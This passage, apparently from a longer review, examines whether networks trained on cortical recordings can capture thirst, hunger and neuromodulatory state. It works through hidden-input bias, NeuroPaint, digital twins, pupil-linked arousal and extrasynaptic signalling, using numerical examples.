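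Studies of hunger are small, and their results are less orderly. Wright, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Differential effects of hunger and satiety on insular cortex and hypothalamic functional connectivity*, scanned 19 people at rest, once fasted and once fed, to see whether hunger changed how activity in the insula and hypothalamus correlated with activity elsewhere in the brain. *Separating Subjective from Objective Food Value in the Human Insula* used electrodes inside the brain. Between 150 and 250 milliseconds after a picture of food appeared, the insula responded more strongly in sated people, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Between 350 and 450 milliseconds, it responded more strongly in hungry people. An fMRI scan, which takes a couple of seconds per image, would blur the two responses together.

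Chen and Wang (2026), in *Exploring partially shared valuation-related neural responses between abstract desirability and food incentive*, tested whether the brain evaluates food in the same way as other desirable things. Ten volunteers rated how much they wanted various objects and events, and how much they wanted to be certain people. They also rated pictures of food, once after about 18 hours without eating and once after a buffet. Both tasks involved frontal areas associated with value, but formal tests found no reliable shared pattern. Ten people are too few to show that none exists. Still, a network trained on what people want when they are comfortable may not predict how those wants change when they are hungry.

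### What a network could learn from the cortex

A network trained on Allen and colleagues' cortical recordings could probably learn that mice have a thirsty state and a sated one. Twenty neurons are enough to tell the two apart better than chance, and information about the state improves predictions. The network could also learn that the Go odour causes sustained activity followed by licking in the thirsty state, but only a brief response in the sated one. It could learn that the thirsty state fades over a session, and perhaps that it fades faster when the mouse earns more water.

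Decoding a state from cortical activity shows that the cortex carries information about it, but not what produced that information. Cortical recordings do not include the blood sensors that start thirst or the signals from the mouth and throat that reduce it. In natural sessions, the blood, the thirst neurons and the cortex all change together, so a network can predict cortical activity well without any equivalent of the blood or the thirst neurons. It may also attribute the effects of unrecorded hypothalamic neurons to cortical neurons.

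A network trained on medial prefrontal recordings from naturally thirsty and sated mice could fail on data from the stimulation experiments. Given activity from a sated mouse whose thirst neurons had been switched on by light, it would presumably classify the mouse as sated and predict no licking, when the mouse actually licked after almost every Go odour. A network trained on the insular recordings by Livneh and colleagues would have the same problem.

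The recordings also don't show how thirst naturally begins, because the mice in all these experiments became thirsty in their home cages before recording started. During recording, their thirst fell except when an experimenter raised it with light. A network trained on these data could learn how thirst ends. If it then ran on its own predictions, its simulated mouse would most likely drift towards satiety and stay there, since every ordinary session in the training data ended that way.

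### The case that the cortical trace is enough

A defender of cortical models can accept all of this and still argue that the trace of thirst is what matters. For most purposes, people want to know how a thirsty brain perceives, decides and acts, rather than how blood concentration changes a channel in the OVLT. Allen and colleagues describe thirst as setting the initial conditions of the brain's activity, from which the response to a smell unfolds. On the defender's view, once the initial conditions are right, the rest of the brain no longer needs the sensors. A researcher could make the model thirsty by moving its activity along the State direction, much as light stimulation did in mice.

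The trace is also simple. A single direction captures about a fifth of task-related variance and appears in nearly every region, so a network could learn it from many of them. The missing part may be simple too. Richman and colleagues needed only two variables, hunger and thirst, and three fitted constants to reproduce how mice divide their choices between food and water. If the hypothalamus contributes little more than a few such variables, a modeller could supply them by hand.

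The insular results give defenders of models trained on cortical recordings another argument. If the insula's background activity tracks the state of the body even when hypothalamic neurons signal a different state, then the cortex has its own estimate of need, and a network trained on enough insular data would learn it. In ordinary life the activity of the thirst neurons matches the body's state, so the mismatch that experimenters create by controlling those neurons with light might never arise.

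This is a good argument for a model that predicts how a brain behaves at a known level of thirst, but a weaker one for a model that is supposed to become thirsty. A researcher has to decide when and how far to move the activity along the State direction, whereas in a mouse changes in the blood determine this. Livneh and Andermann (2021), in *Cellular activity in insular cortex across seconds to hours*, describe brain and body as continually regulating each other, with the organs sending signals about their condition and the brain responding with internal commands and actions such as drinking. The insula needs those signals to track the body. A network trained on insular recordings would have learned how the signals affect insular neurons, but it would not receive any itself.

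The argument is also weaker for drives other than thirst and hunger. Thirst is easier to study because researchers know its sensors, can change it within an hour and can check it by offering water. They have nothing as reliable for loneliness or curiosity. If those motives also leave a trace in the cortex, a network may well learn it, but researchers would have much more trouble finding the right direction or knowing how far along it a contented person should be.

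## Whether unrecorded areas can be inferred from recorded ones

Thirst affects activity in much of the cortex, so a modeller might hope to infer the activity of unrecorded hypothalamic neurons from cortical recordings. NeuroPaint, a network introduced in October 2025 in *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, does something similar for other parts of the mouse brain. It estimates activity in an area missing from one recording using the other areas in that recording and recordings of the missing area from other sessions.

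### How NeuroPaint fills in an area

Suppose one mouse has electrodes in areas A, B and C, and another has them in B, C and D. The aim is to estimate D's activity in the first mouse.

The two recordings contain different neurons, so NeuroPaint first converts them to a common form. A component called a stitcher condenses the activity of the neurons in each recorded area, however many there are, into 48 numbers that change over time. NeuroPaint then represents each area with one token per 10-millisecond step. An unrecorded area gets a placeholder token with a learned code for that area.

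A transformer relates all the tokens to one another and produces a separate set of numbers, called latent factors, for each area. Each area has between 21 and 84 factors, depending on how varied its activity is. A simple readout turns the factors into an expected firing rate for each neuron.

During training, the program hides whole areas and the network has to reconstruct their activity. For each trial, the program draws a fraction between 0 and 60 per cent and normally hides that share of the recorded areas, rounded up. With five recorded areas and a draw of 30 per cent, it hides two. The transformer receives the same input for a hidden area as for one without electrodes, so this trains it directly to infer activity in unrecorded areas.

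The first mouse has no spikes from D to correct the network's guesses, so the researchers added a consistency loss. It measures how the 48 numbers for one area correlate with those for another, and compares the result with an average over many sessions:

consistency loss = sum of [1 − cosine similarity (current correlations, average correlations)]

The sum covers area pairs and trial types. The cosine similarity is 1 when the two correlation patterns have the same shape. The full loss adds this sum to the usual Poisson loss and a small penalty for abrupt changes in the latent factors.

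The method assumes that activity in each area is low-dimensional, so a modest number of factors captures most of it. It also assumes that a consistent mapping, which may be nonlinear, links the factors of different areas. If both hold, the same activity in areas B and C should go with the same activity in area D in every session.

The second assumption is doubtful for drives. When Allen and colleagues activated thirst neurons in sated mice, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex still resembled the sated state. A mapping learned from natural sessions would therefore have wrongly predicted that the thirst neurons were quiet.

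### How well it works

The researchers first tested NeuroPaint on artificial data from a simulated network with five areas of 200 units each. They compared it with a generalized linear model, which predicts the missing neurons' activity directly from the spikes in other areas, and with LFADS, an older neural network that summarizes all the recorded areas with one shared set of factors. NeuroPaint came closer than either to the best achievable score. On a second artificial dataset, with lower and more realistic firing rates, it again scored highest, but the linear model also did very well.

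All activity in the simulated network came from connections among its own units, so the test included no outside input, such as a change in the blood that acts on one area and affects the others later.

For the mouse tests, the researchers used 20 sessions from the International Brain Laboratory map and 40 from the Mesoscale Activity Project. They withheld one recorded area per session throughout training. On the Mesoscale data, the fraction of deviance explained in the withheld areas was:

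| Method | All neurons | Without the worst-predicted 5% |
|---|---|---|
| LFADS | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| NeuroPaint | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The linear model did worse than a constant firing rate for 63 per cent of neurons in the Mesoscale data and 91 per cent in the International Brain Laboratory data. Its average scores were extreme, about −5 × 10²³ on the Mesoscale data, because its last step is an exponential, which can turn a moderate error into an enormous predicted rate. A linear version of NeuroPaint, trained by hiding whole areas, performed about as well as LFADS, so the linear model's failure does not mean that the areas are related in complicated ways.

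The NeuroPaint paper describes the model's lead over LFADS as large, but here it is 0.02. Most of the deviance remains unexplained, although some of it is noise that no model could predict. LFADS scored 0.18 in the co-smoothing test by Andre and colleagues, which hides neurons scattered among visible ones. The data differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a whole missing area is harder to infer than scattered missing neurons.

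These scores also depend on spikes recorded from the withheld area. To turn the inferred factors into firing rates, the researchers fitted a readout to those spikes on 60 per cent of the test trials, then scored it on the remaining 40 per cent. They did the same for LFADS, so the comparison is fair. But for an area with no electrodes, only the factors would be available, with no spikes to fit a readout or check the result.

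The withheld areas were also missing only from particular sessions, so NeuroPaint had learned about them from others. It could not learn the factors of an area that no session included. The eight areas from the International Brain Laboratory map lie in the cortex, hippocampus, thalamus and midbrain, and the eight from the Mesoscale Activity Project lie in the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus and midbrain. Neither set includes a hypothalamic nucleus. Modellers could try adding the lateral hypothalamus, but the data contain too few neurons from the subfornical organ to add that area too.

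### Filled-in activity can look better than the real thing

In one analysis, the researchers tried to decode from the striatum whether a mouse had heard a high or a low tone. Accuracy was 53 per cent with real spikes, barely above chance, and 73 per cent with NeuroPaint's inferred factors. The researchers think the factors did better because electrodes sample only some of the striatum's neurons, while the factors give a cleaner, more complete picture. However, the factors come from other areas, so those areas may have supplied the information about the tone even if the striatum doesn't carry it. Similarly, a thirst signal in a reconstructed hypothalamus could come from the recorded areas.

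The inferred activity also varied less from trial to trial. Across pairs of trials, the factors of an unrecorded area had an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.25 when the area was recorded. This could mean that NeuroPaint removes noise, or that it produces a typical pattern when it has little information. The second possibility would be a problem for drives, because activity in an unusually thirsty mouse differs from the typical pattern. The researchers also trained and tested NeuroPaint on only two kinds of trial from each dataset, such as correct licks to the left and right in the Mesoscale data, which leaves out trials where a sated mouse did nothing.

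### How a model absorbs a hidden input

A small example shows what can go wrong when a model has no recording of an important input. Let x be the activity of recorded cortical neurons and h the activity of unrecorded thirst neurons that drive them:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b h(t)

Here a is how much of its own activity the cortex carries over to the next step, and b is the strength of the hidden input. Suppose that during training h is always proportional to x, so h = kx. Then

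x(t+1) = (a + bk) x(t)

A model fitted to x alone will learn only the sum a + bk. It will predict perfectly, but the fit cannot determine how much of that sum comes from the cortex.

For example, suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.4, and h falls by 10% at each step as the mouse drinks. Once x has settled, it equals h and falls at the same rate, so k is 1. The model learns 0.9 instead of 0.5 because it counts the effect of the outside input as persistence within the cortex. Without input, the cortex would lose half its activity in one step, but the model's version would take between six and seven steps.

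Now suppose the mouse is sated, so x and h are both 0, and an experimenter injects it with concentrated salt. Its blood osmolality rises, and h jumps to 1 and stays at 1 because no water is available.

| Step after h rises | Actual x | Model's forecast from the latest recorded x | Model running on its own forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0 |
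| 4 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Eventually | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 |

If the model receives a new recording at every step, it misses the start of thirst but soon reflects it in its predictions, so its average score could look respectable. The model never simulates thirst if it runs without new recordings.

A longer history can help. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* (Rupe, Vesselinov and Crutchfield, 2022) explains how past values of measured variables can stand in for unmeasured ones. In the example, the rise in x from 0.40 to 0.60 shows that the hidden input is 1, because (0.60 − 0.5 × 0.40) / 0.4 = 1. The paper also notes that purely data-driven models often outperform physics-based ones for systems with few measurements, such as rivers and groundwater.

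A model would have to learn that calculation from its training data, though, and there x always fell by a tenth. The following two rules fit those data equally well:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t)

x(t+1) = 1.4 x(t) − 0.45 x(t−1)

The first rule predicts 0.54 for the third step after the injection, and the second predicts 0.66. The actual value is 0.70. Sessions in which thirst rises, falls and stays level would favour a rule that tracks the hidden input. But even the best rule cannot predict the injection itself, because cortical activity shows no sign of it until it has taken effect.

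### The same error in larger circuits

*Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues, 2018) works out a general version of this problem for networks of spiking neurons. The apparent connection from one recorded neuron to another equals the true connection plus a contribution from every path between them through hidden neurons. In the small example, if the hidden neurons follow the cortex because it drives them, bk is the contribution of the path from the cortex to those neurons and back.

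Brinkman and colleagues simulated 1,000 sparsely connected neurons and calculated the apparent connections among three of them. Some pairs seemed connected when they were not, and one purely excitatory connection seemed to excite at first and then inhibit. Such errors become negligible in large networks if each connection weakens in proportion to the size of the network, but they remain large at the greater connection strengths found in recent experiments. Different complete circuits can also produce nearly identical apparent connections, so recordings from some of the neurons generally cannot reveal the full circuit.

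Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, studied what this does to trained networks. They simulated a "teacher" network, recorded some of its neurons and trained a smaller "student" network to reproduce their activity. For a linear teacher, a long recording and no regularization, their formula for the student's connections amounts to

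student = B_rr + B_rh × (S_hr S_rr⁻¹)

B_rr contains the true connections among recorded neurons, and B_rh contains those from hidden to recorded neurons. S_hr describes how the activity of hidden and recorded neurons varies together, and S_rr describes the same for the recorded neurons among themselves. The part in brackets is the best linear estimate of the hidden activity from the recorded activity, so it plays the role of k.

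Qian and colleagues compared two circuits that can both hold a signal over time. In a line attractor, neurons excite one another just enough to sustain any level of activity along a line. In a feedforward chain, each group passes the signal to the next, and the memory lasts only until the signal reaches the end. They fitted a model to 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit. Both models matched the recorded activity very well, but both had the dynamics of a line attractor. In each model, the slowest pattern of activity lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, although the chain has no such pattern.

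In tests on nonlinear teachers, four training methods all produced some false structure, and giving the student extra hidden units did not prevent it. True line attractors, however, survived the loss of most of their neurons. Partial recording therefore biases the models towards one kind of mechanism, but some inferences still hold. The experiments also assumed that the inputs to the circuit were either known or random noise. Qian and colleagues name unobserved inputs, such as the hidden thirst signal, as a further source of error that their work does not cover.

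This matters for research on drives because some of it uses the same kind of model. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, fitted a dynamical model to hypothalamic neurons in six mice as they met other mice. They concluded that the level of aggression corresponds to a position along a line attractor. Although they recorded from the hypothalamus itself, a slow signal from unrecorded neurons might still look like a memory. Qian and colleagues report that other researchers have since begun to test the line attractor claim by perturbing the neurons.

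### Recording everything would not be enough

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that these errors persist even with unlimited data from every neuron. Standard methods tended to infer connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but unconnected. This happens when the fitted model's neurons behave differently from those in the real circuit, as they do in every model of a brain. Recording the hypothalamus would supply the missing signal, but a network could still connect the hypothalamus to the wrong neurons, because the cortex and the thirst circuit change together in ordinary sessions.

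Information about the wiring can help. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes tests on a simulated zebrafish whose true circuit is known. One group of neurons depended on input from another, but a model without constraints largely missed this input and instead produced false activity circulating within the receiving group. When the researchers supplied a list of which neurons could connect, without the strengths, the model recovered the sign and pattern of the true connections. The kind of wiring map that structural emulation requires could therefore improve a model trained on recordings, even if the map doesn't include synapse strengths.

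### Experiments that would expose the error

To detect that a model has absorbed a hidden input, an experimenter has to break the link between that input and the recorded activity, as the salt injection does. A modeller would train on ordinary sessions, then start the model from a sated state and let it run on its own forecasts, perhaps with the time of the injection as an extra input. If the model has never learned the effect of salt, it will keep predicting the activity of a sated mouse while the real mouse starts looking for water.

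Silencing the thirst neurons of a thirsty mouse would test the opposite case. In the example, if x starts at 1 and h drops to 0, the real activity falls to 0.50 and then 0.25, while the model predicts 0.90 and 0.81. Raising cortical activity in a sated mouse would give the same numbers if the thirst neurons do not respond to the cortex. If their activity follows the cortex, the hidden input rises too, and the model's prediction of 0.90 is correct. Raising cortical activity could therefore show whether the hidden neurons respond to the recorded ones or only drive them.

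Qian and colleagues cite an experiment of this sort in primate motor cortex. When researchers perturbed the neurons with light, models with unrestricted connections did not readily predict the response, but models restricted to a few patterns of connection captured the quick return to normal activity. Das and Fiete suggest a cruder method, using a suppressive input to push the whole circuit far from its usual state, which may weaken the misleading correlations.

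A modeller can also include the input in the training data. *BRAID* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2025) separates a neural population's own dynamics from the effects of inputs, but only measured inputs. For thirst, measuring the input would mean recording the thirst neurons or tracking changes in the blood.

*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) sets out conditions under which recordings that include known interventions can identify a hidden state, up to a change of scale, mixing and offset. One condition is that different hidden states produce different recorded activity. If two levels of thirst produce the same activity in every recorded area, for example, the recordings alone cannot distinguish them. The researchers note that dropping channels can violate this condition, which matters in practice because they discard electrodes at the stimulation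 site, where the current swamps the signal.

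## Neuromodulatory state as a hidden variable

The unrecorded thirst neurons in the worked example added to the activity of the cortex. Neuromodulators are harder to model as hidden inputs, because they mainly change how neurons respond to other inputs, and several of them tend to rise and fall together. A recording-trained model can still account for them with a latent variable, an unmeasured quantity that it infers. This variable usually captures something like arousal, the animal's level of alertness, but recovering the individual neuromodulators behind it is much harder.

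### Gain, excitability and plasticity

A neuron fires little when its input is weak, fires more as the input grows and then levels off. Plotted on a graph, this gives an S-shaped curve, which modellers call the activation function. A neuromodulator can make the curve steeper. *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* (2023) calls the slope the neural gain, and describes work in which changing it in a trained network altered how the network switched between interpretations of its input. A neuromodulator can also change excitability, so that the neuron fires more, or less, at every level of input. A simple formula contains both effects:

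rate = 50 × S(g × input + c)

Here S is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + exp(−x)), g is the gain and c is the excitability. The maximum rate of 50 spikes per second is invented.

| | Weak input (−1) | Medium input (0) | Strong input (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (g = 1, c = 0) | 13 | 25 | 37 |
| Higher gain (g = 2, c = 0) | 6 | 25 | 44 |
| Higher excitability (g = 1, c = 0.5) | 19 | 31 | 41 |

Higher gain widens the difference between a neuron's responses to weak and strong inputs, while higher excitability raises its firing rates for all inputs. *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics* (2024) extends the idea to a whole network. One term in its equation adds a context signal to each neuron's input. Another multiplies the strengths of the connections between neurons by that signal, so the same circuit can process the same input in different ways.

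Neuromodulators also affect plasticity, the lasting change in connections that underlies learning. *Volume Transmission Implements Context Factorization to Target Online Credit Assignment* describes them as a "third factor" in learning, after the activity of the two connected neurons. In its simplest form, the rule is

change in connection = η × sender's activity × receiver's activity × M

where η sets the speed of learning and M is the modulator, such as the burst of dopamine after unexpected water. Suppose η is 0.01, the sender fires 5 spikes and the receiver fires 4. If M is 1, the connection grows by 0.2. If M is 0, it stays the same. An electrode would register the same nine spikes in both cases.

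Electrodes and calcium imaging do not directly detect the noradrenaline in the fluid around a neuron. Its concentration depends on how much nearby fibres release, how far it spreads and how fast cells remove it. Its effect depends on the neuron's receptors, because it tends to excite neurons through one family of receptors and quiet them through another. Spike recordings contain only the resulting change in firing, mixed with the effects of everything else that affects firing.

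### One state for two chemicals

The simplest model of this kind has one slow state, z, that scales every neuron's response:

rate of neuron i = its usual response to the stimulus × (1 + wᵢ z)

z(t+1) = a z(t) + random noise

When a is just below 1, z changes slowly. Training estimates each neuron's weight, wᵢ, and the value of z over time from the way responses grow and shrink together across many neurons.

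Suppose that in the real brain two chemicals control the scaling, noradrenaline (N) and acetylcholine (A), so that the correct factor is 1 + pᵢN + qᵢA. As long as nobody interferes with the mouse, the two rise and fall together and N equals A. The factor then simplifies to 1 + (pᵢ + qᵢ)N, and a single z can stand in for both chemicals, with wᵢ = pᵢ + qᵢ. The following values are invented:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
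|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of noradrenaline (p) | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Effect of acetylcholine (q) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weight the model learns (w) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

When the mouse is drowsy, both chemicals, N and A, are at 0, and each neuron responds to a picture with 10 spikes per second. When the mouse is alert, both are at 1. Giving the alert mouse a drug that blocks noradrenaline receptors has the same effect as setting N to 0 while A stays at 1.

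| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy, actual and model | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half alert, actual and model | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Alert, actual and model | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Alert with the drug, actual | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| Alert with the drug, model's best fit | 15 | 15 | 10 |

The model is exactly right until the drug is given. Afterwards, the best fit sets z to 0.5, implying that the mouse is half alert, although its acetylcholine is at the alert level. The predictions for neurons 1 and 2 are each wrong by 3 spikes, in opposite directions. No value of z can correct the prediction for neuron 3, because the two chemicals cancelled out in that cell during training and the model gave z a weight of 0 there.

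A second latent variable helps if the chemicals sometimes vary separately during training. The model can then fit all three neurons, with or without the drug, but it still cannot identify the chemicals. For neuron 1,

0.8N + 0.2A = 0.5(N + A) + 0.3(N − A)

Yamins hopes to use a brain model to predict how psychiatric drugs act, and many of those drugs act mainly on one or two neuromodulators. But two variables that follow N and A fit the recordings exactly as well as two that follow their sum and their difference, so a researcher who wanted to simulate a drug before giving it to an animal would not know how much to change each variable.

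### A digital twin of the visual cortex

A modeller can give the model external signs of the animal's state instead of inferring that state from neurons. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, using a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex that is accurate enough to replace the mouse in some experiments. The twin consists of four networks trained together.

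| Part | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Film frame, eye position | An estimate of the image on the retina |
| Modulation | Running speed, pupil size, rate of change of pupil size | Eight numbers that describe the mouse's state |
| Core | The retinal image and the eight numbers | 512 features for each location in the scene |
| Readout | The core's features at one location | The expected activity of one neuron |

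The modulation part has a memory, so the eight numbers depend on the recent past as well as the present. The model copies these numbers to every location in the scene, so they are a shared signal, like z in the simple model.

The researchers trained the core on eight mice, using about 66,000 neurons and more than 900 minutes of responses to natural films. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to each new mouse. Their main score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted so that 1 is the best any model could achieve given the noise. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse brought the median score above 0.65. Models trained from scratch on each mouse needed more than an hour of data.

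The twin also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus it was not trained on, including still photographs, flashing dots and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of film data were enough for a score above 0.55, while models trained from scratch again needed more than an hour. Wang and colleagues also compared each neuron's preferred orientation in the animal with its preferred orientation in the twin. Among the 11 per cent of neurons with the sharpest preferences in the twin, the median difference was 4 degrees.

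These tests used different pictures and different mice, but did not vary the animals' condition. All the mice watched passively with their heads held still, and the researchers did not test the twin on a drugged or water-deprived mouse. They also refitted the modulation part for each new mouse, so it did not carry over between animals.

Removing the modulation part lowered predictive accuracy by only 2.8 per cent, but this figure probably understates how much arousal affects any single response. The main score averages each neuron's responses over repeated showings of the same film. The mouse may be alert in one showing and drowsy in the next, so averaging removes much of the variation that the modulation part is meant to predict.

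### What the pupil reveals

The pupil is a reasonable input because it changes size with alertness even when the light stays constant. Reimer, McGinley and colleagues (2016), in *Pupil fluctuations track rapid changes in adrenergic and cholinergic activity in cortex*, tested which neuromodulators these changes follow. Two of the team, Jacob Reimer and Andreas Tolias, later worked on the twin.

A study in awake mice used a calcium indicator to image either the noradrenaline fibres that run from the locus coeruleus to the cortex or the acetylcholine fibres that run there from the basal forebrain, while filming the pupil. Both kinds became more active before the pupil dilated, noradrenaline fibres by about 1 second and acetylcholine fibres by about half a second. Noradrenaline activity closely followed the speed of dilation, while acetylcholine activity followed the pupil's size. When the mouse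 walked, acetylcholine activity stayed high throughout, but noradrenaline activity began to fall soon after the walk started.

Pupil size and its rate of change, two of the twin's inputs, therefore carry partly separate information about two chemicals. The twin could in principle have learned something closer to N and A than to a single z, but Wang and colleagues did not measure either chemical to check.

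To check that the active fibres were releasing the two chemicals, Reimer and colleagues also injected the cortex with cultured human cells. They had engineered each cell to carry a receptor for one of the chemicals and to glow when that chemical arrived. The glow increased when the mice walked, which confirmed that the fibres were releasing both chemicals. The cells take seconds to respond, so this experiment could not test the rapid changes.

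Later studies differ on how closely the pupil follows each source. In *A functional topography within the cholinergic basal forebrain for encoding sensory cues*, activity in one part of the basal forebrain accounted for as much as 80 per cent of the variation in slow pupil changes. *Pupil diameter is not an accurate real-time readout of locus coeruleus activity* found that the pupil dilates more when the locus coeruleus fires more, but that pupil changes accurately predict only a small fraction of its spikes from moment to moment. Locus coeruleus neurons responded consistently to identical light pulses, but the size of the resulting pupil response varied from session to session. The two results may differ partly because slow averages are easier to predict than individual spikes.

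### Arousal across the whole brain

Arousal affects far more than the visual cortex. *Physiological arousal as a predominant source of individual differences*, a study of human brain networks, cites modelling in rodents in which arousal alone explained a large fraction of spontaneous brain activity. This is encouraging for modellers, because a single variable would account for much of the activity in areas with very different functions. However, the human study's title suggests that arousal also contributes to differences between people. If people differ in how their arousal fluctuates during a scan, a model fitted to several people could represent this as a difference in brain organisation.

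One experiment gives a good reason not to equate this variable with noradrenaline. *Arousal elicits a brain-wide hemodynamic wave independent of locus coeruleus noradrenergic tone* used ultrasound to measure blood flow throughout the brains of mice. Each rise in arousal came with a wave of activity that began deep in the brain and ended in the cortex. Using light to raise or lower locus coeruleus activity for sustained periods changed the size of the blood-flow signal, but the wave that accompanied arousal remained largely intact.

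This is a real counterpart to the drug in the worked example. A model that learned to treat its arousal variable as noradrenaline would presumably have predicted a much larger change in the wave. Noradrenaline also acts on blood vessels, so the change in signal size is hard to interpret.

Human evidence for the link between these nuclei and the cortex is weaker. *The ascending arousal system shapes neural dynamics* (Munn, Müller and colleagues, 2021) found that bursts of activity in the locus coeruleus and basal forebrain coincided with particular changes in the cortex, which it attributes to gain. But the study used fMRI, which has trouble isolating a nucleus as small as the locus coeruleus.

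Modellers can also include arousal without including any chemical. *Arousal-driven critical roaming reproduces human functional connectivity dynamics* (Pathak and Battaglia, 2026) models coupled cortical areas and represents arousal as slow random changes in excitability, input gain and noise. As in human brain scans, the pattern of correlations between the model's areas was sometimes stable and sometimes changed rapidly. Such a model can be useful for studying attention or wakefulness, but it has no setting that corresponds to a dose of a noradrenaline blocker.

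One number may also be too few to describe neuromodulatory state. *Coupling of pupil- and neuronal population dynamics reveals diverse influences of arousal* argues against the older view that the arousal nuclei broadcast a uniform signal to the whole cortex. Groups of neurons within each nucleus send fibres to different targets, and receptors vary across the cortex, so the same change in pupil size accompanied different effects in different areas. *Pupil-linked arousal differentially modulates cell-type-specific sensory processing* suggests that earlier studies of arousal gave inconsistent results because they averaged over cell types that behave differently. The simple model allows for some of this variation through the weights, wᵢ, which can be positive for one neuron and negative for another.

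### Networks with a built-in modulator

A network needs some way to change its own gain if it is to reproduce these effects, and a standard recurrent network, whose connections are fixed after training, has no explicit one. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, added one in the form of a second, smaller network that changes slowly. Its outputs scale the connections of the main network:

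connections = s₁ × pattern 1 + s₂ × pattern 2 + …

Each pattern is a fixed set of connections learned in training, and each s is a number between 0 and 1 that changes over time. In a simplified version of the network without outside input, activity along one pattern fades with a time constant of

τ / (1 − s)

The researchers set τ to 10 for the main network, which gives a time constant of 10 when s is 0, 20 when s is 0.5 and 100 when s is 0.9. The small network can therefore control how long the main one retains a signal. Costacurta and colleagues show that s works much like the forget gate in a long short-term memory network, a standard design in machine learning. The visual cortex twin uses networks of this type in both its modulation part and its core, so it already has components that can imitate changes in gain.

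In one test, the network had to measure the time between two cues and later produce a ramp of the same duration. After training on four intervals, it made smaller errors than a comparable network with fixed connections, both on those intervals and on longer and shorter ones it had not been trained on. In another test, the researchers trained it on three tasks, froze the main network and retrained only the small network on a fourth. It learned the fourth task more consistently than the comparison network, although the comparison network had more parameters to retrain.

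The researchers trained these networks on tasks rather than on brain recordings, so s₁ need not correspond to dopamine or any other chemical. The connections can return to their earlier strengths when a task ends, so this kind of scaling reproduces a neuromodulator's temporary effects but not the lasting changes that the plasticity rule describes.

### Measuring a chemical alongside the spikes

Researchers can also measure the chemical by making neurons produce a receptor protein that glows when a particular transmitter binds to it. They collect the light through a thin optical fibre, a method called fibre photometry. The brightness shows relative changes in the chemical near the fibre's tip, averaged over many cells, but does not directly give a concentration.

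*Modeling Neuromodulator-Driven Cortical Dynamics with Low-Rank Recurrent Neural Networks*, a conference poster from the Paris Brain Institute, combines this method with a model trained on neural recordings. The researchers recorded spikes from many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of mice while measuring noradrenaline, then fitted recurrent networks to reproduce the activity of individual neurons. In each network, the noradrenaline level either served as an extra input or changed one of three things: the gain of the sending neurons, the gain of the receiving neurons, or the connections.

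The fitted networks had a line attractor at intermediate noradrenaline levels, which collapsed to a single resting point at low or high levels. The researchers predicted that the cortex would respond most strongly and vary most at intermediate levels, and the recordings confirmed this.

A state that only scales responses up or down could not produce this pattern, because the effect reverses as noradrenaline rises. The line attractor may not be real, since Qian and colleagues found that partial recordings can produce false ones. The confirmed prediction makes the account more credible, although other mechanisms might also make activity most variable at intermediate levels.

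The network receives measured noradrenaline as an input, so it does not have to infer it. A harder version of the task would withhold the sensor signal and have the network estimate noradrenaline from the spikes.

### Signals that bypass the wiring

Some chemical signals act quickly enough to resemble ordinary connections between neurons. The best evidence comes from the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring is fully mapped. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated single neurons with light in 113 worms and recorded which others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 passed a strict statistical test for functional connection, meaning that activity in the first neuron changed activity in the second by some route.

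The wiring map predicted these responses poorly, even after the researchers fitted the strength and sign of every known connection to the measurements. They suspected that some signals travelled outside the synapses, as chemicals that drift through the fluid between cells. To test this, they repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts one major way of releasing such chemicals, which include monoamines such as dopamine and small proteins called neuropeptides.

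In normal worms, activating the neuron RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it is only weakly and indirectly wired to. In the mutants, these responses were reduced or absent. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in normal worms but not in the mutants. Some of the signals that depended on this kind of release arrived in less than a second. Their measurements also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

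A structural emulation built only from a wiring map would leave these routes out. A model trained on recordings has an advantage because its data include the responses, whatever route the signal took. But it would probably represent the chemical as a connection between the two neurons, and so predict the wrong response in an animal that could not release the chemical.

The results may not carry over fully to mammals. The worm is tiny, and a chemical that crosses its head quickly might arrive too late or too diluted in a larger brain. The researchers also immobilised the worms, which were already less active than normal ones. But mammals do use neuropeptides. AgRP neurons, which help drive hunger, are named after one they release.

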